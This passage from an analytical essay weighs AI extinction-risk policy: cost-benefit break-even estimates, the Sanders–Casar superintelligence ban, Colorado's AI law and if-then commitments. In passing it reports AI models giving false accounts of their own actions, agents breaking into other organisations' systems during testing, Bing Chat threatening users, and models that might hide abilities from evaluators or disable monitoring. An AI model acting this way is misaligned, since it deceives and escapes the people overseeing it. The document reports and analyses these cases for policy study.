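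*r* × *p* × *L* > *c*

Dividing both sides by *r* × *L* gives the break-even probability, *p*\*:

*p*\* = *c* / (*rL*)

The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a rule costs $220 billion a year, about 0.2% of what the world produces. If eight billion people die and each life is worth $1 million, the loss is $8 quadrillion. With an *r* of 0.1, the break-even probability is $220 billion ÷ $800 trillion, or 0.0275% a year. Other values of *r* give very different answers:

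| Share of the risk removed (*r*) | Break-even probability per year | Equivalent over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0275%, or about 1 in 3,600 | 0.27% |
| 0.01 | 0.275%, or about 1 in 360 | 2.7% |
| 0.001 | 2.75%, or about 1 in 36 | 24% |
| Zero or negative | None is high enough | None is high enough |

The first row best supports acting now. To reject that rule as too costly, a sceptic would have to be confident that the danger is below 1 in 3,600 a year, and it is hard to see what would justify that confidence. The assumed value of a life is also low. The US Department of Transportation uses more than $13 million, which would make the break-even probability at least 13 times lower.

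But the result depends on *r* as much as on *p*. The risk must be a hundred times higher to justify a rule that removes a thousandth of it than to justify one that removes a tenth. In his speech, Sanders quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI causes extinction within a few decades, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Spread evenly over 30 years, that is about 0.35–0.74% a year. A risk of that size would easily justify the rule in the first row and narrowly justify the second, but not the third. Even someone who accepts Hinton's estimate should therefore oppose a $220 billion rule that removes less than about 0.4% of the risk.

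If *r* is zero, the rule costs money and prevents nothing, so no probability is high enough to justify it. If *r* is negative, the rule makes extinction more likely, and it does more harm the more dangerous AI is. This could happen if a ban drove research to less careful developers or into secret laboratories. A pause might also let computing power accumulate, making progress more sudden when research resumed.

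The formula replaces one unknown number, *p*, with another, *r*, but legislators have some control over *r*. They can make a rule harder to evade, pay for inspectors and negotiate with other countries. They can also study how well similar rules have worked, whereas they can do much less to find out *p*.

The cost is also uncertain. If a ban prevented the world from becoming much richer, *c* might be $2.2 trillion a year instead of $220 billion, and the break-even probability would rise tenfold.

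### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most far-reaching proposal in Congress to act before the risk is measured. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of other advanced AI. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

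Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence before introducing their bill. Their one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Current models arguably already match people across a broad range of tasks, so this definition might have banned products that millions of people use. The definition in their later announcement, which Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains".

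The new wording is narrower but still hard to apply. Officials would have to decide which domains to count, and whether to compare a system with an average adult or with the best specialist in each field. The bill also covers any system capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, regardless of how it performs on other tasks, and officials could not safely test for that capability directly.

This may be why the bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which are easier to test for. According to Roll Call, these include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. Casar says the bill would also prohibit "AI building AI". Some of these bans might apply to existing models. Researchers have observed models giving false accounts of their own actions in laboratory tests, so a strict reading of "deceive"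 could cover a wide range of behavior.

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, though the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the number every year. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any not yet released. The threshold is the same as the EU's, so the pause would affect dozens of models rather than a few experimental systems. The ban on modifying models could prevent developers from fixing safety faults, unless the department or Congress made an exception.

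The Standard reports that the pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had established its safety rules. Any delay would therefore hold up the companies, whereas under existing US law they can keep building while legislators argue. A president who opposed the law would also have a reason to fill the department's posts, because leaving them empty, which normally weakens a regulator, would prolong the pause.

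Once the pause ended, companies would need a federal charter to build advanced AI and would have to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities, Scripps News reported. They would submit plans before development and need approval before deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. The bill applies the strong precautionary principle to advanced AI, since developers would have to satisfy regulators first. It goes further on superintelligence, which would stay banned regardless of any evidence of safety unless Congress changed the law. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement set conditions for lifting the prohibition it proposed.

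The 20-year maximum prison term would apply to company decision-makers and others who recklessly broke certain provisions, and some people could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could forfeit their intellectual property and face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as dissolving the company and permanently ending its business. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Such severe penalties follow from the argument for precaution, because a court couldn't punish anyone after an extinction and the threat of punishment therefore has to deter people beforehand.

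Sanders's office supported the bill by citing incidents in 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems without permission. These incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of a model during testing, but much weaker evidence that a future model could kill everyone or that this bill would prevent it.

A person can take the danger seriously and still oppose the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for confronting superintelligence, but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". The bill's prospects remained poor after the November elections. Sanders plans to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. But Wiblin counts 56 Democratic Senate seats in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI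 disaster*, which is 4 short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster and 11 short of the 67 needed to override a veto.

### When precaution forbids everything

Sunstein's best-known objection to the strong precautionary principle is that it forbids every option, including regulation. Building superintelligence might kill everyone, so the principle forbids it. But banning it might prevent a cure for cancer, or leave a country defenceless against a rival that ignores the ban. Nobody can prove that these harms won't happen either, so a legislator who consistently demanded proof of safety could neither allow the technology nor ban it.

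This objection is convincing against the strong version as a general rule, but less so against the narrower versions. Principle 15 doesn't forbid anything, and Gardiner's conditions apply only when one option has an unacceptable outcome that another avoids. Supporters of a ban also point out that Congress could repeal it and a delayed cure could still arrive, while nobody could reverse an extinction. Their argument relies on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

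The patients who died waiting for the cure wouldn't come back, and past precautions have sometimes done serious harm. A supporter has to argue that these losses, however terrible, are smaller than the death of everyone. That seems right in most cases, but the argument fails if the ban itself increases the chance of extinction, say by preventing people from developing a defence against an engineered pandemic. Both the ban and the technology could then lead to extinction, and legislators would again have to compare the probabilities.

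### Tiny probabilities and competing catastrophes

Another worry is that if extinction is bad enough, any story about it, however improbable, could justify almost any expense. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward or punishment. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if the stakes he names are high enough, multiplying them by the tiny probability that he is telling the truth still favors paying.

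The break-even formula avoids this problem if it counts only people alive today. With a loss of $8 quadrillion, even eliminating a one-in-a-billion annual risk is worth only $8 million a year, far too little to justify a $220 billion rule.

The problem returns if legislators also count future generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that at least 10<sup>16</sup> people could live on Earth in the future. If each life is valued at $1 million, the break-even probability for the rule that removes a tenth of the risk would fall to about 1 in 4.5 billion a year. People can't distinguish a risk that small from zero, and they could invent countless other dangers that are just as likely. Supporters can reasonably answer that they don't need to rely on such small probabilities, since Hinton's estimate is many millions of times higher. They might also borrow Gardiner's requirement that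 a threat be realistic. But someone has to decide which threats meet that requirement, and people who find the extinction scenario fanciful will say it doesn't.

Even if legislators consider only realistic catastrophes, they may not be able to afford to prevent all of them. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck found that society may do best to leave some catastrophes unaddressed, even when preventing each one would be worth the cost on its own. In their model, the benefits of preventing several catastrophes add together, while the costs multiply. Every precaution leaves people poorer, so giving up more income for the next one hurts them more.

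Suppose society would give up half its income to eliminate either of two equally serious dangers, and eliminating each one costs 40%. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. Paying for one leaves 60% of income, while paying for both leaves only 36% (0.6 × 0.6). If the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of income, a common assumption in economics, society does better to eliminate one danger than both, though eliminating both is still better than eliminating neither.

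An argument for AI rules must show more than that extinction would be terrible, because a pandemic or a nuclear war would be terrible too. Legislators would need to know whether the same money and expertise could prevent more harm elsewhere. Some measures might help with several dangers. Controls on dangerous pathogens, for example, would protect people whether or not an attacker used AI.

Martin and Pindyck's result matters much less when precautions are cheap. Ten rules that each cost 0.2% of income would together cost about 2%, so paying for one would hardly affect whether people could afford another. Testing and reporting rules for a few AI developers would probably cost far less than 0.2%. A permanent ban on superintelligence could cost much more if the technology would have made people a lot richer, so its supporters have to weigh it more carefully against measures to prevent other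 catastrophes.

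## The case for waiting until the risk is better understood

Most serious writers who want legislators to wait would still accept inexpensive process rules, such as duties to report accidents or publish safety plans, and some want them. These writers object to bans, licences and limits on what developers may release, at least while nobody knows how large the danger is.

Some people who favor waiting doubt that AI could cause extinction at all. Others think it might, but expect rules written now to fail. New evidence of danger could persuade the first group without convincing the second that legislators know how to write a good rule.

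### AI as a normal technology

The best-known doubters are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They also wrote the argument against extinction estimates that Tokson answers. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They expect AI to change society a great deal, but slowly, because organisations take a long time to build products around a new capability and change how they work.

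In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting against the intentions of its developer or user, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements effectively ruled out an impact. More observation would not settle the chance of a nuclear war in the same way, because that depends on events that have not happened yet.

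Astronomers knew they had time to take more measurements of the asteroid because its possible impact was seven years away. If AI is like the asteroid, there is an obvious case for studying it before restricting anyone, but nobody knows when superintelligence might arrive.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the danger mainly because of how companies adopt technology. They argue that a company won't put a system in charge of anything important until it has done well at less important work. If a robot sent to buy paperclips "as quickly as possible" ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. A cleverer system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending, but they treat this as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect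 deception.

This argument is fairly convincing for systems that companies deploy in stages. It is much less convincing for systems that cause harm during testing, before anyone has come to trust them on smaller jobs, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, which is society's capacity to deal with harm and keep functioning. Much of this work is done before any harm occurs. In phishing, for example, criminals send emails that trick people into giving up their passwords. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a thief, so a rule for the model will either block honest users or miss criminals. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work better, and they work whoever wrote the email. To guard against engineered diseases,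 Narayanan and Kapoor want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders and governments to track dangerous materials.

They contrast this with nonproliferation, measures that keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licences or a ban on publishing model weights. Because many organisations already know how to build capable models and training is getting cheaper, enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. A single leak could defeat the policy. If everyone relied on a few approved models, a flaw in one would affect every product built on it, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

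Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also for the Knight Institute. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people because of harms that have not yet occurred, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal government procedures. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. The Sanders bill clearly has the first feature. It also has the second when the worry is misuse, since it would restrict developers to stop criminals, but less so when the worry is that a developer will lose control of its own system. A ban passed by both chambers of Congress would not bypass normal government procedures.

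An obvious objection to relying on resilience is that humanity can't recover from extinction. Resilience could still help by stopping an attack early, for instance when someone orders the DNA. It offers less protection against a system that can defeat many defences at once. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as encouraging developers to publish models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. A legislator who isn't sure whom to believe could leave those proposals out and adopt the ones Narayanan and Kapoor describe as useful in any future, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems.

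Narayanan and Kapoor also object to licences and bans on moral grounds. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. I find this argument less decisive than they do, because reasonable people can also reject the belief that superintelligence is safe, and they would have to live with the danger if companies built it.

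### Innovation without prior permission

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, has long defended what he calls "permissionless innovation". In his 2014 book of that name, he argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that governments should deal with problems as they appear. He thinks anyone who wants to stop an experiment must first make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. This is roughly the opposite of the Wingspread Statement, which puts the burden of proof on the innovator.

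Thierer's favourite example is the internet, which American officials in the 1990s mostly let companies build without asking permission first. Officials did try to restrict encryption, because they worried that criminals would use it to hide their messages. The government imposed export controls, proposed a way for officials to read private communications and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, court rulings and executive action eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. The officials were right that criminals would use encryption, but they greatly underestimated its value to everyone else.

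Thierer's approach can tolerate some harm from technology as long as people notice mistakes and correct them, so it has the same trouble with extinction as Collingridge's trial and error. He allows for precaution when a harm is likely, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Extinction would be irreversible and catastrophic, so his disagreement with people who want a ban is mostly about whether it is likely and how soon it could happen.

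### Accepting the danger but distrusting early rules

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, thinks the stakes could be enormous but that it is too early for comprehensive regulation. He published *A Moving Target* the day after the Senate removed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and was glad the moratorium had failed. But he admitted that if the US government asked him for an ideal AI policy, he could not give a very strong answer.

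Leicht doesn't think anyone knows whether a comprehensive law should regulate models, the larger systems built from them or AI companies. The right choice depends on how developers will build advanced AI. Legislators can't predict this by watching who buys chips, because the same chips have many uses. They could wait to see how AI affects jobs or economic growth, but Leicht warns that this might be too late if AI improves suddenly.

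He admits that this position is uncomfortable, and his case for patience doesn't depend on the danger being remote. He thinks policy researchers urgently need better ideas, and that legislators should meanwhile pass transparency rules, which remain useful however developers build AI.

Others support similar policies because they think AI is dangerous. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that Western countries must not slow their defences while adversaries improve their weapons.

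### Five costs of a premature rule

People who favour waiting usually have some combination of five concerns. A premature law can target the wrong thing, be hard to repeal, favour large companies, delay the benefits of AI and use up political support.

The EU's AI Act, which lawmakers had to redraft when general-purpose models appeared, is the standard example of a law aimed at the wrong thing. Leicht adds that the technology changed again after the redraft, when developers began using more computation to answer questions and releasing models in frequent small updates. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a related mistake, in which a law labels all AI used in insurance or hiring "high-risk", although one system may decide who gets a job and another may turn scanned forms into text. The usual reply is that laws can regulate companies instead of techniques, or require information instead of particular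 safeguards. This approach works well for disclosure but doesn't help much with a ban, which has to specify what people may not build.

Laws are hard to remove because repeal needs the same majorities as enactment, and legislators are usually busy with something else. In 1986 Congress let officials obtain emails more than 180 days old from a service provider without a full search warrant. Storage was expensive then, and an email left on a server for six months looked abandoned. By 2016 people routinely kept old emails, and the House voted 419–0 to require a warrant, but the Senate didn't pass the bill. A sunset clause would have forced both chambers to decide whether to keep the rule, though they might have renewed it, as Congress did with most of the PATRIOT Act's expiring surveillance powers.

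Regulation can favour large companies because much of the cost of complying, such as hiring lawyers and auditors, is fixed whatever the company's size. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied what happened when the EU began enforcing its data protection law, the GDPR, in May 2018. They tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, used by more than 27,000 websites. A week after enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, so market concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained relative to others. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted among advertising suppliers.

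The American frontier laws largely avoid this problem by placing most duties on large developers. If anything, they slightly favor small companies. Licensing is harder to design this way. If the danger comes from the model, a regulator can't easily exempt a small company that builds an equally capable one, so newcomers would have to pay for approval before they had anything to sell.

Delayed benefits are easy to overlook, because people blame a regulator for approving a harmful product more often than for holding back a useful one. In February 2020, the American government's coronavirus test kits were faulty. Hospital and university laboratories could make their own tests, but emergency rules required federal authorisation before they could use them on patients. The Food and Drug Administration relaxed the requirement on 29 February, after the virus had been spreading for weeks. The rule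 had a sensible purpose, since a bad test can be worse than none, but it also held back good tests when they were urgently needed.

A ban on superintelligence might similarly delay medical discoveries. A reporting duty that takes a few employees' time would probably cause very little delay. The possibility of delay is therefore a good argument against a long pause, but not against the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

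Loss of political support is the hardest of the five drawbacks to measure. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, and paid for it with a surcharge on the people who would benefit. The surcharge infuriated them, and Congress repealed most of the law the next year. The expansion had included a prescription drug benefit, and Congress did not pass another until 2003. Politicians remembered the repeal, though I doubt it explains all of the delay.

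Narayanan and Kapoor report that sceptics of catastrophic AI risk came together in 2024, especially during the fight over SB 1047. Some were companies protecting their interests, but others were scholars who thought the government was overstepping its authority. SB 1047 therefore helped to create an organised opposition, but California still passed the weaker SB 53.

Waiting is also politically risky, because legislators who put off a law until after a disaster may write it in a panic. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any information about bomb-making on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied to people who knowingly helped a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that governments that neglect resilience now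 may later adopt more burdensome and less effective measures. People who dislike heavy regulation therefore have a reason to want a moderate law in place before a disaster.

### The Colorado AI Act

Colorado tried to regulate AI early. Its law concerned discrimination, not catastrophic risk, but opponents of early regulation often cite it, and it has gone through nearly every stage they warn about.

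In 2024 Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, sponsored SB 205 to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and medical care. He had worked with James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, on identical bills that other states could copy. As the Colorado bill neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor threatened to veto Maroney's bill, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Colorado Governor Jared Polis's administration wanted Rodriguez to set up a task force instead, but he went ahead without Connecticut because he thought AI was developing faster than legislators could write policy for it.

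Colorado's AI bill passed the House by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7. Governor Polis signed it "with reservations" on 17 May 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes*, 2024). He thought it might hold back a valuable industry, and asked people to improve it before it took effect on 1 February 2026. The attorney general's office worried instead that the bill had too few safeguards.

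Legislators tried to amend the law in their regular 2025 session and failed. In August, Polis called them back, mainly to close a $750 million budget gap, but also to reconsider the AI law. They considered four competing AI bills, and more than 150 lobbyists took part, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. On the Sunday night, consumer groups and the technology industry seemed close to a deal. By Monday morning the talks had failed, and Rodriguez rewrote his bill so that it only delayed the law until 30 June 2026, as The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. Representative Brianna Titone took her name off the bill and said the big technology companies "do not want any liability".

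On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to overturn the law, and the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The attorney general and xAI then agreed to pause enforcement, and a federal magistrate judge approved the agreement on 27 April, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026). Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 189, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time," Rodriguez said in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

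The new law drops most of the duties to look for discrimination in advance, and gives people more help after a decision has gone against them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains:

| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "High-risk" AI systems in consequential decisions | Automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions |
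| Developers | Assess discrimination risks and report significant ones to the attorney general | Tell customers about intended uses, training data and known limits |
| Organisations using the tools | Risk-management programmes, annual reviews, notices and appeals | Notices, explanations within 30 days of an adverse outcome, correction of wrong data and human review where commercially reasonable |
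| Start date | 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Even the replacement law may not take effect on time. Colorado adopted detailed rules for it in late November 2026. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI then had 28 days to ask the court to block the law, and the attorney general could not enforce it until 14 days after the court ruled on that request. For two and a half years after Polis signed the first law, no company had to carry out the main duties it imposed.

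### What Colorado does and doesn't prove

Colorado is good evidence that a broad early law can fail, but weaker evidence that the law failed because legislators acted before they understood the danger. The published accounts attribute the rewrite to complaints about cost, industry pressure, the lawsuit and an approaching deadline, with little mention of new findings on discrimination. If lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem, waiting to learn more might not have helped.

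Legislators also had little trouble removing the law, which they replaced by overwhelming majorities before it took effect. One explanation is that many businesses expected to pay for it and hardly any had adapted to it yet. An early law is probably harder to remove once powerful companies have complied and benefit from the burden it puts on their competitors.

The effect on political support was mixed. Rodriguez kept his position and sponsored the replacement. But President Trump singled out Colorado's law in his December 2025 order against state AI regulation, so a law about hiring and loans became an argument against state AI laws in general, including those on frontier models.

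The comparison with catastrophe also has limits. Colorado's law covered any organisation that used AI for certain decisions, including schools and small businesses, whereas the frontier laws cover a handful of very large companies that already employ safety staff. Officials can also study discrimination by comparing how often a tool rejects men and women, and some of the harm can be repaired, as when an employer reconsiders someone it wrongly turned down. The delay still hurt people the law might have protected, as the Center for Democracy & Technology complained in Colorado Politics' *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026), but Colorado could still try again.

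Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on harms that AI is already causing, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. A legislator could have agreed with them about extinction risk and still voted for Colorado's first AI law.

### What compliance costs

Opponents of early rules often say that compliance is expensive. By early December 2026, no American frontier-safety law had been in force for a full year, so nobody could have measured a year of compliance costs. Leicht gives no figure for the cost, and neither do Kapoor and Narayanan in their 2026 essay.

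Estimates of compliance costs exist for other kinds of AI law. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected compliance to cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or roughly 5–9% of the system's value in total. But this was a forecast, and it concerned products such as recruitment software, which have little in common with a frontier model.

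The debate over Colorado's AI law produced strong claims about cost but little measurement. Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that Governor Polis feared high costs for the state, local governments and businesses. Palantir, a software company that moved its headquarters from Denver to Florida, had warned investors that complying with such rules could be "difficult, onerous, and costly". But Palantir gave few reasons for the move, and companies routinely list anything that might hurt them when they warn investors about risks. In October 2026 Crenshaw, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, fairly complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its new rules would cost.

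A rough calculation suggests that frontier developers can afford to comply with disclosure rules. If a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for most of the American duties, needed 20 extra employees at $300,000 each, it would spend $6 million a year, or 1.2% of revenue. A company with $50 billion in revenue could hire ten times as many people for about 0.1%. These staffing numbers are guesses, and they leave out the largest possible cost, which is the income a company loses if a rule stops it from releasing a model. Bans are designed to stop releases, which disclosure rules rarely do.

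### What would persuade this camp

Narayanan and Kapoor mention several observations that could change their assessment. They call how quickly people adopt new AI applications a key metric, because regulators might not be able to intervene in time if organisations rapidly handed important decisions to AI. They would also have more reason to support restricting access to models if AI began to help attackers more than defenders. If research found that the assumptions behind catastrophic misalignment hold for systems that companies are building, the risk would no longer be speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

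Leicht would need reliable signs that developers have settled on a way of building advanced AI that will last long enough for a law to fit it. Proof that current models were extremely dangerous would make him more worried, but he still would not know what to regulate. Thierer would need a convincing case that the harm was likely and close.

Some of this evidence could arrive too late. Leicht makes this point about waiting for real-world effects, and a rapid handover of important decisions to AI could be hard to reverse by the time anyone had measured it. Narayanan and Kapoor define a speculative risk as one that research could resolve, but they also doubt that evidence will settle the disagreement between people who see AI as normal technology and people who expect superintelligence. If they are right, a legislator who waits for the experts to agree may wait indefinitely. It would be more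 useful to ask each side now what rate of adoption or test result would change its mind.

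## The case for rules that gather evidence or take effect when danger signs appear

A legislature could write the answers to that question into law. Supporters of this approach think lawmakers don't have to choose between acting now and waiting. They want process rules immediately, so that developers produce evidence about the danger, and trigger rules that restrict developers only if that evidence shows warning signs.

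### Why ignorance can be a reason to regulate

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) explains the difference between substantive and process rules with an example from the food industry. Banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Officials who don't know whether an ingredient is harmful have a reason to hesitate over a ban, which would be a serious mistake if the ingredient is safe. They have much less reason to hesitate over a label, which is cheap and gives people information. The paper concludes that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules on AI, but is a reason to go ahead with process rules.

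Casper and colleagues apply the same reasoning to compute thresholds. Governor Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. They accept that this matters when a threshold determines which models a company may deploy. But if it only determines which models a company must register, a mistake results in some unnecessary paperwork.

The argument works well for rules that impose little burden, but some process rules are burdensome. A law requiring developers to finish a year-long safety trial before each release would be a process rule, but it would delay a model as much as a one-year ban. Legislators therefore still have to consider how much burden a rule imposes, whichever kind it is.

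### What the existing evidence leaves out

Casper and colleagues also argue that the evidence legislators already have is biased, so a legislator who relies on it will neglect some dangers. Several of their examples bear on extinction risk:

- Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it.
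- Some effects are hard to measure in a laboratory. Researchers who examined tests of whether AI systems are harmless found that many of them mostly measured how capable the systems were.
- A good safety record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, in 1986.
- AI companies carry out or pay for much of the research on AI.

These are good reasons not to treat a lack of evidence as proof of safety, but they don't show that the danger is large, and some biases could exaggerate it. For example, researchers who study dangerous behaviour get more attention for alarming results than for dull ones. Requiring every developer to report the same things would help with both kinds of bias.

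### Fifteen ways to get more evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives that legislators could pursue without first deciding which risks are real. Under these objectives, developers would register frontier models with the government, including models they only use internally. They would assess the risks themselves and have outsiders assess them too. They would document their computing resources and security measures, report serious incidents, and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

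Some of these rules would require very little. The objective on shutdown, for example, would have developers document whether they have procedures for shutting down their models, so a developer with no procedure could comply by saying so. SB 1047 would have gone further and required developers to be able to shut a model down. The milder rule would still let the public and regulators find out which developers have no shutdown procedure.

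Their most unusual proposal is to let courts compare a company's safety documents with its competitors'. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because plaintiffs could use the documents against them. A company that looks hard for problems can therefore end up in a worse legal position than one that doesn't look. If every developer has to keep such documents and a judge can compare them, the company with the least documentation looks bad.

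In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues examined let courts make this comparison. The United States fully met only one of the 15 objectives, because it had a government AI safety institute. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted several of the others.

### The argument over "evidence-based" policy

Casper and colleagues were partly answering a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors, who wanted policymakers to require strong evidence before adopting "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues worried that companies would use such demands to delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did. They also complained that five of the 17 authors had not disclosed their ties to AI companies.

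The two groups are now closer than this quarrel suggests. In a fuller version of their argument in 2025, Bommasani and his co-authors listed their industry ties, acknowledged that companies had misused scientific uncertainty in the past, and said that policy should speed up the production of evidence. They want major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and governments to monitor the harm that models do after release. They also want legal protection for outside researchers, who have to try to break a model's safeguards to find out whether they hold. That often violates the company's terms of service, so researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued.

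Some differences remain. Bommasani and his co-authors want governments to encourage testing before release, while Casper and colleagues would let governments require it. Bommasani's group is also warier of compute thresholds. The most important difference for extinction risk is that the group emphasizes marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people can already do with existing technology, such as a search engine. This is a sensible way to study biological weapons, because researchers can compare people who use AI with people who use only the internet. It is less useful for loss of control, since a search engine can't escape from its developer, which leaves little to compare an AI system with.

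Bommasani's group, which includes the sceptic Arvind Narayanan, also recommends deciding in advance which evidence should lead to which response. Governments already do this in areas such as disaster policy. People who disagree about whether or when the evidence will appear can still work together on what to do if it does.

### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, set out this idea for AI in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company or government commits itself in advance: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, then certain safeguards must be in place. One of his examples is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A law based on it might work as follows, with numbers that are only illustrative:

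1. **Capability.** The law names the danger sign, which is that a model enables untrained people to do the laboratory work behind a biological weapon.
2. **Test.** Evaluators give 100 novices the model and another 100 only the internet, and ask both groups to carry out harmless work that needs similar skills. The law's limit is 10 successes. Five people succeed with the internet and 20 with the model, so the model is over the limit.
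3. **Safeguard.** The developer must show that users can't get this help from the model, even by trying to trick it, and that thieves would find it very hard to steal the weights.
4. **Consequence.** If the developer can't show this, it may not release the model. It may also have to stop training more capable ones until the safeguards are ready.

People who disagree about the danger can accept a rule that imposes restrictions only if testing shows that a model exceeds a set limit. Those who think no model will ever exceed the limit expect the rule to require little more than testing, while those who expect a model to exceed it next year get a restriction when it is needed. They could agree on a ban only if they first agreed that the danger was serious.

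They would still have to agree on the test. With a limit of six successes, a few lucky novices could cause a false alarm, while with a limit of 50, the law could miss a model that made an attack much easier. A test for loss of control is even harder to design, because evaluators can't safely let a system try to escape, and a system able to deceive its developer might hide its abilities during the test. Legislators could instead use real incidents as the danger sign, such as a model disabling its monitoring during ordinary work.

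### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act combines process rules with a power to stop a model. The sponsors' July text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides developers into three tiers. Each tier has the duties of the one above it in this table as well as its own:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report with each release; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
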